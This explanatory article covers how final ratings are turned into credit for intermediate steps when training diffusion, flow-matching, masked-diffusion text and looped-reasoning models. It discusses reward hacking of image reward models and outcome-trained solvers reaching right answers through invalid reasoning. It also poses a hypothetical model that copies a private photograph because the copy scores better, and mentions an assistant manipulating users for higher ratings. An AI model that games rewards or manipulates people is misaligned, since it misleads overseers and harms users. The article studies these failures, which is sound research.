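# How Judgments of Finished Outputs Are Assigned to Intermediate Steps in Diffusion, Draft Refinement and Latent Reasoning

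## How whole-draft generation works and how a final rating trains it

In machine learning, credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each of many steps contributed to a result that is known only at the end. It arises in training a chess program on wins and losses, and in training a generative model on ratings of its finished work. The problem is easier to approach in the familiar kind of language model, which writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, because every step produces a visible token and a reader who dislikes the answer can often point to where it went wrong.

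An image generator starts with random noise and revises the whole picture dozens of times. Some text models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several passes, in any order. Others do part of their reasoning in lists of numbers that are never turned into words. Such generation is "non-sequential" only in a limited sense. Its steps happen in order, but each may change the whole output, so no finished part of the output can be credited to a single step.

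An intermediate state is what exists after some but not all of the steps, such as a noisy image or a half-masked sentence. A trajectory is the series of states from the start to the finished output. People usually see only the finished output, and their rating, comparison or correctness check is a final judgment. Training has to convert that single judgment into credit, a number for each step that makes the model more or less likely to take that step again.

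### A picture, a sentence and a sum

Suppose a user asks an image generator for a red cube on a blue sphere. The developers of the model took real images and spoiled them with random noise, a little more at each step, until only noise remained, and they trained a neural network to run the process backwards. In the notation that Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) use in *DPOK*, the spoiling step and the learned repair step are

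$$q(x_t \mid x_{t-1}) = \mathcal{N}\left(\sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1},\ \beta_t I\right), \qquad p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t) = \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_\theta(x_t,t),\ \Sigma_t\right).$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean image, $x_T$ is pure noise, $\beta_t$ sets how much noise step $t$ adds, and $\mu_\theta$ is the estimate of a slightly cleaner image from the network, whose parameters are $\theta$. To make the cube and sphere, the system, called a diffusion model, draws a random $x_T$ and applies the repair step $T$ times, with the prompt as an extra input.

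Many newer generators use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (Savani, Kveton and colleagues, 2026) describes the version in which a straight line joins each image $x_0$ to a sample of noise, $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$, where $x_1$ is now the noise and $t$ runs from 0 to 1. The network $v_\theta$ learns to predict the velocity along that line, $x_1 - x_0$. Generation starts from noise at $t=1$ and follows the predicted velocity back to $t=0$ in small steps.

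The order in which the picture appears is not arbitrary. Natural images hold most of their energy in broad shapes and little in fine texture, while noise has the same energy at every scale. Savani and colleagues work out the ratio of signal to noise at spatial frequency $k$ (low for layout, high for edges and grain) as

$$\mathrm{SNR}_t(k) = \left(\frac{1-t}{t}\right)^2 \frac{1}{|k|^{\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

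The first factor is about 0.012 at $t=0.9$, 1 at $t=0.5$ and 81 at $t=0.1$. In the early steps, therefore, only the lowest frequencies rise above the noise, and these steps determine that there is a cube and that it sits on top. Steps near the end add the grain of its surface. Flow-matching models now generate images, video, speech and 3D shapes (Liu, He and Li, 2026, *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*). Many credit-assignment experiments use one of these models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

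A masked diffusion language model works similarly on text, but it starts from blanks instead of noise. *D²-Monitor* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The prompt stays fixed and every position after it starts out masked. On each pass the model predicts a token for every position at once, using the context on both sides. The system fills the masked positions with those predictions, then masks a fraction of them again, chosen either at random or because the model has least confidence in them. Suppose the question is why the sky is blue and the answer has eight words. The first pass might keep "scatters" and "blue" and mask the other six positions again. The next might add "Air" at the front and "red" near the end, and after two more the sentence reads "Air scatters blue light more than red light." In this basic scheme a word that survives its first remasking is never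 changed, so a few words can be traced to a particular pass, which makes it less difficult to assign a final rating to individual passes for text than for images. But the words a pass keeps also influence the predictions for every position still masked, on both sides.

Such models are now in commercial use. The company Inception released Mercury 3 on October 19, 2026. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that the model generates 1,068 tokens a second and that early customers use it for customer support, tutoring and web navigation. LLaDA 2.0, an open model, has 100 billion parameters.

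Hidden-state computation is harder to picture. A user might ask a model when a train that leaves at 9:40 and takes 85 minutes will arrive. A model can only get so far in a single step of computation, a limit researchers call its depth. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains the usual remedy, in which the model writes an intermediate result into a scratchpad and reads it back as input. A looped model has a second remedy. It sends the vector that represents the current token through the same block of layers several times before it writes anything. Each pass rewrites the entire vector. One pass might add the hour and another the 25 minutes, or the computation might not divide into such parts. The model then outputs "11:05", but the vectors in between are not in any language. The model still emits its tokens one by one, so the non-sequential part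 of the computation happens inside each token.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) presents a model of this kind, small enough for a laptop, that runs its middle layers three times for every token. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI uses the technique in part of its Astra model, and that OpenAI says it has limited the extent so that the written reasoning stays legible. ByteDance Seed's *Recycler* (2026) uses another method, passing the previous token's hidden state to the next step along with the token itself.

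### From comparisons to a number

People are poor at giving pictures marks out of ten and fairly good at saying which of two they like better. So the usual raw material is a pile of pairs: a prompt $c$, a preferred output $x^w$ and a rejected one $x^l$. Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, describe the standard way of turning that pile into a score. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every output has a hidden quality $r$ and that the chance of a rater preferring one output to another depends only on the difference:

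$$P(x^w \succ x^l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(c,x^w) - r(c,x^l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two outputs have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to prefer either one, and if one leads by 1, the rater prefers it with a probability of about 73%. Developers then train a network $r_\phi$, the reward model, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(c,x^w) - r_\phi(c,x^l))$ over the pairs. The formula uses only differences between scores, so a score of 3.2 means nothing by itself. Raters can also rank more than two outputs, and a generalization of the formula covers those rankings.

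The reward model then replaces the human raters, because training needs more judgments than people could practically give. A modest run of 1,000 updates, each on 32 prompts with four images apiece, needs 128,000. Fan and colleagues used ImageReward, which its developers trained on a large set of human assessments of images and prompts. PickScore is another reward model common in the image literature. Where an answer is either right or wrong, as in arithmetic or counting the objects in a picture, experimenters use an automatic checker instead. Developers also often have a strong language model make the comparisons instead of people, because it is cheaper. Most results on credit assignment therefore concern a program's prediction of how people would judge finished outputs. Training can also push a generator toward images that the reward model scores highly but people dislike. Researchers call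 this reward hacking, and Liu, He and Li consider reward models for images especially prone to it.

### What a rater could make of an unfinished state

Intermediate steps are hard to rate directly. A rater shown the cube and sphere at $t=0.9$ would see static. In the popular latent diffusion models, which run the whole process in a compressed space, the state is not even a picture until a decoder turns it into one. Reward models are no better at scoring these states, because their developers trained them on clean images. Savani and colleagues report that even the noise left in the final samples of one common training method degrades the scores.

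The usual way around this is to rate a forecast. At any moment a diffusion or flow model can give its best guess at the finished image, and this guess is the clean estimate. For flow matching it takes one line of algebra. If $x_t$ lies on the straight line and the velocity is $x_1 - x_0$, then

$$\hat{x}_0(t) = \mathbb{E}\left[x_0 \mid x_t\right] \approx x_t - t\,v_\theta(x_t,t,c).$$

(Savani and colleagues print the predicted noise where the velocity appears here. By their own definitions, that would give $(1-t)x_0$, so it looks like a mistake.) The network already computes the velocity at every step, so the estimate takes almost no extra computation. Getting an estimate is even easier with a masked diffusion language model, because each pass already produces a guess for every position. A hidden vector doesn't come with a ready-made estimate like these.

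The clean estimate is an average of the pictures that the noisy state could still become. If the cube could still end up on the left or on the right, the estimate shows a faint cube in both places. A reward model can score this blurred picture, but that score may not equal the average score of the two sharp pictures. To get a sharper picture, Savani and colleagues ran the model ahead from the noisy state for five quick steps without added randomness and scored the result. This gives a real picture, but only one of the many that the state could have led to.

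### Generation as a series of decisions

In 2023 two groups, working independently, found a way to train diffusion models on a final score that sidesteps the question of how good the unfinished states look. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) counts their methods, DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization) and DPOK, among the first to treat denoising as a Markov decision process, the standard formalism of reinforcement learning, in which an agent in some state takes an action, lands in a new state and collects a reward. The translation runs as follows:

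$$s_t = (c,\,t,\,x_t), \qquad a_t = x_{t-1}, \qquad \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) = p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c),$$

$$R(s_t,a_t) = \begin{cases} r(x_0,c) & \text{if } a_t = x_0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The state is the prompt, the time and the current noisy image. The action is the next, slightly less noisy image, $x_{t-1}$, and the policy $\pi_\theta$ is the diffusion model. The chosen image becomes the current image in the next state without further change. The reward is zero at every step except the last.

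To make good images more likely, one would ideally raise the probability of the finished image, $p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)$, but nobody can compute it because it sums over every path by which noise could have turned into that image. *VGGRPO* (2026) explains that the decision process helps because each step is a Gaussian whose log-probability is easy to compute exactly. The reward need not be differentiable, so it can be a black box, such as a checker or a person's verdict. If the reward is differentiable, one could instead pass gradients back through the whole chain of steps, but Fan and colleagues found that this used a lot of memory and could be unstable.

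Here is how the score reaches the steps. The goal is to raise the expected reward $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x_0,c)\right]$. The probability of a whole trajectory is the product of its steps, so its logarithm is a sum, and the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$ gives

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_0,c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

This is REINFORCE, the oldest form of the policy gradient. The trainer generates some images, scores them, and adjusts the parameters to make every step of each image's trajectory more probable, in proportion to the score. For a Gaussian step, this means pulling the network's guess $\mu_\theta$ toward the state that the random draw reached. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action's credit can at least exclude the rewards that came before it. Here the only reward comes at the end, so each step gets the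 full $r$. The estimate is right on average over many trajectories but crude for any single one, since a step that nearly ruined the picture is weighted by the same score as the step that rescued it.

Flow matching uses deterministic steps, so there is no random choice whose probability training could raise. Flow-GRPO, which most later work on images builds on, solves this by adding noise at every step in a way that, in theory, leaves the distribution of states at each time unchanged.

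DPOK penalizes the fine-tuned model for diverging from the original, because a model trained only to raise its score may overfit to the reward model and lose skills it had. Ideally, the penalty would be the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' distributions of finished images. Those distributions can't be computed directly, so DPOK uses an upper bound, the sum of the KL divergences at each step. In tests on Stable Diffusion, this method generally beat supervised fine-tuning on reward-weighted examples, both in how well images matched their prompts and in how good they looked. The penalty is the only part of the training signal that differs from step to step, but it reflects how likely the original model was to take a step, not whether the step was good.

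### Better than what?

If all scores are positive, the plain policy gradient makes every sampled step more likely and relies on the better ones being pushed harder. It is more efficient to ask whether a result beat expectations. Two definitions make this exact. The value of a state is the average final judgment to expect if generation continues from there, and the advantage of a step is how much it changed that expectation:

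$$V(x_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x_0,c)\mid x_t, c\right], \qquad A_t = V(x_{t-1}) - V(x_t).$$

The second formula is this simple only because all the reward comes at the end and the chosen action is itself the next state. If the model completes a half-made picture a hundred times with an average score of 0.60, and a hundred completions from one step later average 0.68, that step has an advantage of 0.08. Replacing $r$ with $A_t$ in the policy gradient leaves the gradient's average unchanged and removes much of its noise, but estimating $A_t$ this way takes two hundred completions for one step of one picture.

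The classical answer is to train a second network, a critic, to predict the value of any state. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm for training language models on human feedback, does so. A good critic is hard to train, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without one. It generates several outputs for the same prompt and compares each with the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}.$$

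Take four pictures of the cube and sphere. Their mean score is 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.255.

| Picture | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | +0.30 | +1.18 |
| B | 0.70 | +0.10 | +0.39 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| D | 0.20 | −0.40 | −1.57 |

Training makes the trajectories of A and B more likely and that of D less likely, and leaves C alone. If the scores were instead 0.609, 0.607, 0.606 and 0.602, the advantages would be exactly the same, although no rater could tell these pictures apart. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the differences, and subtracting the mean removes the overall level, so the best of four bad pictures can get the same advantage as the best of four good ones. If all four scores are equal, the group provides no training signal.

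The full GRPO objective limits how far one batch can move the model. For each step it takes the ratio $\rho_t$ of the step's probability under the current model to its probability under the model that generated the batch, and it maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

Once a step's probability has grown by more than a factor of $1+\varepsilon$, a positive advantage no longer pushes it higher. The last term is the same kind of brake as in DPOK. The advantage $A_i$ is indexed by trajectory, not by step, so Flow-GRPO gives every step of picture A the same +1.18. This rule is known as equal credit. Liu, He and Li count more than 200 papers that have built on Flow-GRPO since mid-2025, and many of them try to replace this rule.

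### Training on pairs directly

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. If one maximizes expected reward with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible model satisfies $r(c,x) = \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original model. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula cancels the extra term and leaves a loss on the pairs themselves:

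$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^w\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w\mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^l\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l\mid c)}\right)\right].$$

The model learns to raise the probability of the preferred output, relative to its starting value, by more than that of the rejected one. For diffusion models, the formula again depends on $p_\theta(x\mid c)$, which nobody can compute. Diffusion-DPO replaces it with a bound that has one term per noise level, so it also spreads a judgment of two finished images over all the steps. The developers of Stable Diffusion 3 applied Diffusion-DPO to their large base models, and Liu, Shao and colleagues consider that stage pivotal to the model's results.

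All of these methods use outcome-based feedback, which consists only of judgments of the finished output. Process-based feedback consists of judgments of the individual steps, such as a teacher's marks for the working as well as the answer. The distinction is not always clear. A trainer who evaluates the clean estimate after every step gets a separate score for each one, and the literature often calls these scores process rewards. But they come from a model of what people think of finished pictures, applied to a forecast of the finished picture, so nobody has judged the steps themselves.

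## What it means for an intermediate step to be good

An intermediate step can be good in at least three senses. A *helpful* step raises the expected final judgment, so its advantage, $V(x_{t-1}) - V(x_t)$, is positive. A *finished-looking* step produces something that resembles the finished output or agrees with it. An *acceptable* step is one that a person would approve of if they saw and understood it, whatever the result. Reward models and answer checkers score finished outputs, so at best they identify helpful steps.

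### Cases where the senses come apart

Early in generating the picture of the cube and sphere, at $t=0.9$, one step may settle that the cube goes on top. That step is very helpful, but a viewer would see only static. Near the end, the model may add crisp grain to a cube that it has wrongly put beside the sphere. This makes the picture look more finished without bringing it closer to what the user asked for.

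Suppose a user asks for a portrait of a tired nurse, and the training images included a private photograph of a real nurse. In the early steps, the clean estimate is a recognizable copy of that photograph. Later steps change the face, hair and room until even her family wouldn't recognize her. Raters see only the final image and like it, partly because the photograph gave it a natural pose. The early steps were helpful, and their clean estimates looked fairly finished, but the nurse would probably object to them. One could reasonably argue that these steps are acceptable because the copying harms nobody if no trace of her survives. But raters who see only the final image can't judge whether the copying was acceptable, because they don't know it happened.

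A real example from reasoning appears in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022). A model was asked how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It correctly found that he uses six masks a day. It then wrote that "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day", added that there are two days in a day, and multiplied six by two. The final answer, 12, is correct, but the step that produced it is garbled and contains a false statement.

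Other invalid steps are much harder to spot. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a salt marsh has 21 manatees, each with 21 salivary glands. A solver who needs the number of glands per manatee but uses the number of manatees gets the right number from the wrong quantity. Only a check of which quantities each step uses would catch this error.

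A step can also be acceptable but unhelpful. A model that finds the answer key among its files and ignores it does what most people would want but lowers its expected score. Valid reasoning is only one part of acceptable conduct, since a flawless derivation can be used to commit fraud. Most of the evidence is about validity, though, because experimenters can measure it.

### Why exact credit is indifferent

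These cases suggest an argument about any training that relies on final judgments:

1. The training signal depends only on the finished output.
2. The exact credit for a step is the change it makes to the expected final judgment.
3. Two processes can yield the same finished outputs while one of them behaves unacceptably on the way.
4. So exact outcome credit cannot favor the acceptable process.

The algebra is short. Write $V(c)$ for the average score on a prompt before the model has drawn any noise, and count the draw of the noise as a step. The value of the finished image is simply its score, so the credits along a trajectory add up to

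$$\big(V(x_T)-V(c)\big)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V(x_{t-1})-V(x_t)\big)=r(x_0,c)-V(c).$$

The intermediate values cancel when the credits are added up, so two routes to the same picture have the same total credit, though they may spread it differently over the steps.

Suppose that the portrait model starts from the private photograph half the time and composes from scratch the other half, and that its images average 0.80 either way. The value is 0.80 both before and after the choice, so both options have an advantage of zero and training does not push the split in either direction. The argument therefore shows that outcome-based training does not distinguish between two methods that score equally, not that it makes models behave badly. But small differences in score can then decide which method the model learns. If copying gives better poses and averages 0.84, the value before the choice is 0.82,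 copying has an advantage of +0.02, composing has one of −0.02, and copying gradually becomes the habit. If copying averaged 0.76 instead, training would remove it, but because of the lower score and not because the photograph is private.

All three premises are open to challenge.

### The penalty for leaving the original model

It is not strictly true that the training signal depends only on the finished output. The penalty for departing from the original model, which DPOK, Flow-GRPO and many other methods use, acts on every step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, apply the formula behind DPO to whole trajectories, for the case in which each action fully determines the next state (as it does in denoising). The best policy then gives a trajectory $\tau$ a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau)\exp(r(\tau)/\beta)$, where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$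 is the original, or reference, model. For two trajectories, this gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(\tau_1)}{\pi^*(\tau_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(\tau_1)-r(\tau_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

If the rewards are equal, the last factor is 1 and the odds stay what they were in the reference model. A model that was three times as likely to copy the photograph as to compose from scratch remains three times as likely. The penalty therefore does distinguish between processes with equal outcomes, but it does so by preserving the reference model's preferences, which helps only if that model behaved well. It also protects those preferences only weakly when the reward favors the other process. With $\beta=0.1$, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

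Experiments on written reasoning also suggest that the starting point matters a great deal, whether or not the penalty is the reason. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the answer. To measure how much a model relied on its reasoning, they cut the reasoning off at each token, made the model answer immediately, and recorded how much the probability of its eventual answer shifted. If the probability hardly shifted, the model had in effect chosen its answer before it reasoned. They also measured whether a second model could recover the answer from the reasoning without seeing the question.

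In the main run, on a model with 3 billion parameters, reliance on the reasoning fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and the recoverability of the answer fell on 17. Tasks that started low on either measure rarely improved. The experimenters then repeated the training on eight tasks that had ended near zero, but first had the model imitate 64 worked explanations from a stronger model. Reliance rose to about 0.4 during the outcome-only training that followed, compared with about 0.05 without the explanations.

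### An experiment with grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran what they described as the first comprehensive comparison of outcome-based and process-based feedback on a natural language task. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. In the outcome-based version, they gave the model five worked examples, had it write 96 solutions to each training problem, and trained it to imitate the ones that ended in the right number. They repeated this for several rounds. In the process-based version, they trained the model to imitate solutions that people had written out in full.

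At test time, each model again generated 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected one. Human annotators then read solutions with correct answers and marked the wrong steps. The trace error is the share of these solutions with at least one wrong step.

| Training | How one solution was picked | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
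| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then right answers only | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Right answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Step reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Outcome reward model's scores | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
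| Imitation, then outcome reward model's scores | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |

The top two rows are close to a natural example of two processes with equal outcomes. The models gave wrong answers about equally often, but the one trained only on right answers made mistakes on the way to a correct answer nearly twice as often (19.8% against 11.4%). These trace error rates are uncertain, though. The 19.8% becomes 7.9% if both annotators had to object and 31.7% if only one did, and the range for the 11.4% overlaps with this one.

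Uesato and colleagues trained an outcome reward model to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right, and a step reward model to predict human labels of whether the steps so far were right. The outcome reward model's predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognizing a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. Training the prompted model on the outcome reward model's scores, instead of directly on right answers, reduced trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%.

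This is consistent with the claim that exact credit does not distinguish sound steps from unsound ones. An exact predictor of the final judgment would have given the solution about Tyrion's masks nearly full marks, since it ends in 12. The outcome reward model improved the reasoning because its predictions were inexact and relied on a cue that, in grade-school arithmetic, happened to be soundness. Uesato and colleagues warn against generalizing from this result, because wrong steps seldom lead to right answers in mathematics, but bad conduct can improve outcomes in other domains. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users may get higher satisfaction ratings.

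### Ties broken by accident

Practical credit rules nearly always rely on a proxy for a state's value, because nobody can compute the exact value. *AutoPSV* (2024), for example, comes close to the exact definition. It trains a scorer on outcomes to estimate the chance of eventual success after each step, and it marks a step as an error if that estimate falls by a large enough proportion. If the scorer is more confident about fluent sentences, fluent steps will get the credit.

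In one documented example, training with answer-only rewards makes solutions longer, even though nobody decided that length was good. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that this happens because long solutions reach the right answer more often on average than short ones. The extra text may be useless on simple problems, and they suggest that this is why models overthink.

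Even feedback on individual steps can reward the wrong feature, though later comparisons show that it can raise accuracy. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports that Lightman and colleagues, who had people check every step of the training solutions, improved performance by about 8% over outcome labels. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, returned to GSM8K with a half-billion-parameter model and replaced the human annotators with a program. Its step reward was the fraction of a solution's calculations that matched those in a reference solution, with a penalty for excessive length. This reward alone gave 63.7% accuracy, compared with 53.8% for a reward on the final answer alone.

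The reasoning got worse, however. In a sample of 45 questions, the model trained on the step reward produced only 10 logically well-formed solutions, compared with 18 for the model trained on final answers and 27 for a model trained on a mixture of nine parts step reward to one part answer reward. The abstract credits step rewards alone with more valid steps, but these counts suggest the opposite. The sample is small, so the exact ranking may not hold up. Still, the result makes sense because the reward counted a step as good when its calculation matched one in a finished reference solution, and a model can produce many such matches in a rambling, contradictory text.

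Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, had trained the same small model on final answers alone. They found fewer local errors in solutions with correct answers. They call a lack of local errors "coherence" and distinguish it from validity. The evidence is weak because the language model that tagged the errors was right on only 57.8% of the human-annotated test cases.

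### When bad steps give bad answers

Perhaps processes with equal outcomes are rare where it matters. If a task is hard enough, unsound work will usually fail, and a reward for the answer will also select for sound work. Wen and colleagues make this precise for GRPO. Let $p$ be the share of sampled solutions whose reasoning is sound. Let $a$ be the chance that a sound solution reaches the right answer, and $b$ the chance that an unsound one does. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, the average advantages in a large group are

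$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p)(a-b)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{unsound: } -\frac{p\,(a-b)}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If 40% of solutions are sound, and sound ones succeed 90% of the time and unsound ones 30%, then $\sigma$ is about 0.50 and the averages are +0.72 and −0.48. Training will favor sound reasoning although nobody checked it.

Both averages depend on the gap $a-b$. When the gap is zero, both averages are zero, which is the indifference that the argument predicts. When unsound solutions succeed more often, the signs flip, and Wen and colleagues accept that training may then reinforce incorrect reasoning. This is a good reply to the claim that outcome rewards never improve the steps, but it does not show that they improve steps in tasks where bad conduct works.

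The researchers compared a model with 32 billion parameters before and after outcome-based training, and counted a solution only if an automated judge accepted both the reasoning and the answer. On the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics competition, the trained model did better even when each model had up to 1,024 attempts. The benefit was less clear on easier problems, and there was no sign of one on a set with many physics questions. The researchers also ran their own training. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easy training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. GRPO can do little about such flaws, because a group in which every answer is right provides no training signal.

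Human graders have found many flaws of this kind. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had mathematics graduate students read solutions to 146 competition problems by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two 2025 models trained on outcomes. The models got 80.1% of the answers right, but the graders accepted the reasoning behind only 49.6% of the right answers. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, they accepted none of the 13. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) also describes olympiad solutions that reach their answers by trial and error or by generalizing from a few cases. Both results show that the flaws were present after training, but not that training caused them.

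More recently, *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) studied problems that models fail to learn from outcome rewards, even though they sometimes answer them correctly. The reasoning behind those correct answers was poor and did not improve during training. On these problems, sound and unsound reasoning may lead to the correct answer about equally often.

Puduppully and colleagues trained small language models on artificial word problems for which a program records every quantity and dependency, so they could check the reasoning exactly. The models had supervised training on valid worked solutions, so the results bear on whether right answers require valid steps, not on the effects of rewarding correct answers. On familiar problems, the models' answers and reasoning were correct together, but on longer ones, correct answers sometimes came with invalid reasoning.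 On the hardest problems, 31.6% of correct answers did. More than half of those invalid solutions had no errors in grammar or arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities.

They then deliberately damaged the training solutions. Models that learned from solutions to *unrelated* problems still answered 82% of familiar problems correctly, but mostly because many of those problems were short. On problems with fifteen operations, they got about 20% right, not far above the 15% from always answering zero. Long problems therefore seem to require steps related to the question, but those steps don't have to be valid. After training on solutions with a light (10%) shuffle of their words, a model answered 60.1% of the hardest problems correctly, compared with 58.0% after clean training, even though none of its solutions passed the checker.

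### Judging reasoning that the model prints

Another objection to the idea of equal outcomes is that the steps may be part of the output. This is clearest in a formal proof, because a proof checker rejects the whole proof if any step is invalid. Ordinary written reasoning can also be judged. Yu and colleagues added a second reward, either for reasoning that the model relied on or for reasoning from which another model could recover the answer. Rewarding one generally improved the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. This supports the claim that models can do equally well by different processes, and shows that a trainer who can read the process can choose between them.

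The trainer then rewards the written text. *TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) presents a program that labels each sentence of a model's reasoning by type, such as claim, evidence or qualification, and scores how well the sequence fits a theory of argument. Used as a reward on GSM8K, this score improved results by 9.9% over the original model, more than a reward for accuracy alone did. But the score depends only on sentence types and their order, so a well-built argument from a false premise could score highly.

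A noisy image or a hidden vector is not displayed, and a planning model trained only to predict value does not have to represent anything else about the steps it considers. For these systems, the objection matters only if someone inspects the intermediate states, and rating those states has effects of its own.

### What the 2025 theorem covers

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia and colleagues found that a learner loses surprisingly little if it sees only the total reward of each trajectory, instead of a separate reward for every step. This might seem to make it unnecessary to define what makes an intermediate step good.

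The learner has $n$ recorded trajectories of $H$ steps each, with totals $R=\sum_{h=1}^{H} r^*(s_h,a_h)$, where $r^*$ is the true reward for taking action $a_h$ in state $s_h$. It picks the step-reward function $\hat r$ whose sums best fit the recorded totals, by least squares. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for any policy $\pi$,

$$\big|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)\big| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

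$J(\pi)$ is the true expected total reward of $\pi$, $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is its estimate, and $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often $\pi$ visits the pair to how often the policy that collected the data does. The result assumes that the data are independent samples from one fixed policy, that the true reward function is among the candidates, and that the total is exactly the sum of the step rewards. The bound is useful only if the data also cover the states that the new policy will visit.

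An estimate could overrate one step and underrate another so that the errors cancel and it still matches every recorded total. It would then mislead the learner about a policy that takes only the overrated step. The proof rules this out for states that appear often in the data. Many different beginnings lead into such a state and many different endings lead out of it, and the two are independent given the state. The errors before and after the state would therefore have to cancel in every combination, which is possible only if each is nearly constant.

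In ordinary text generation this works less well. The state is all the text so far, so trajectories that have diverged never meet again, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the coverage condition is then nearly as demanding as coverage of whole trajectories. The restriction to recorded data also matters. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) constructs a two-step problem for a learner that explores for itself. If the reward function has $d$ dimensions, a learner that receives only total rewards needs a number of samples exponential in $d$, whereas about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples with step rewards are enough to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy.

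A second theorem by Jia and colleagues supports the argument about indifference. It rests on a standard identity, in which $A^\mu$ is the advantage of a step measured against any fixed policy $\mu$:

$$J(\pi)=J(\mu)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H}A^{\mu}(s_h,a_h)\right].$$

Since $J(\mu)$ is a constant, rewarding each step with its exact advantage leads to the same best policies as rewarding only the outcome. Any two processes that score equally on the outcome also score equally on their summed advantages. Subtracting the value of the state before the step is essential. If the step reward is instead the Q-function, the expected total after the action, the learner is rewarded repeatedly for being in a good position. Jia and colleagues give an example in which the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at least a third of the full reward range.

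All these guarantees are about expected reward. A step's true reward here is its share of the total, so a fault in a step counts only if it lowers $R$. If copying the nurse's photograph carried a true penalty of 0.5, the total for that portrait would have to be 0.5 lower, so the final judge would have to know about the copying. A rater who sees only the finished portrait does not know about it. In the denoising process, the true reward is zero at every step except the last, so a record of step rewards would add no information to the final score. The annotators who worked for Uesato and colleagues provided a different kind of information, because they could object to "two days in a day" even though the answer, 12, was correct.

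## Dividing one final verdict among the steps

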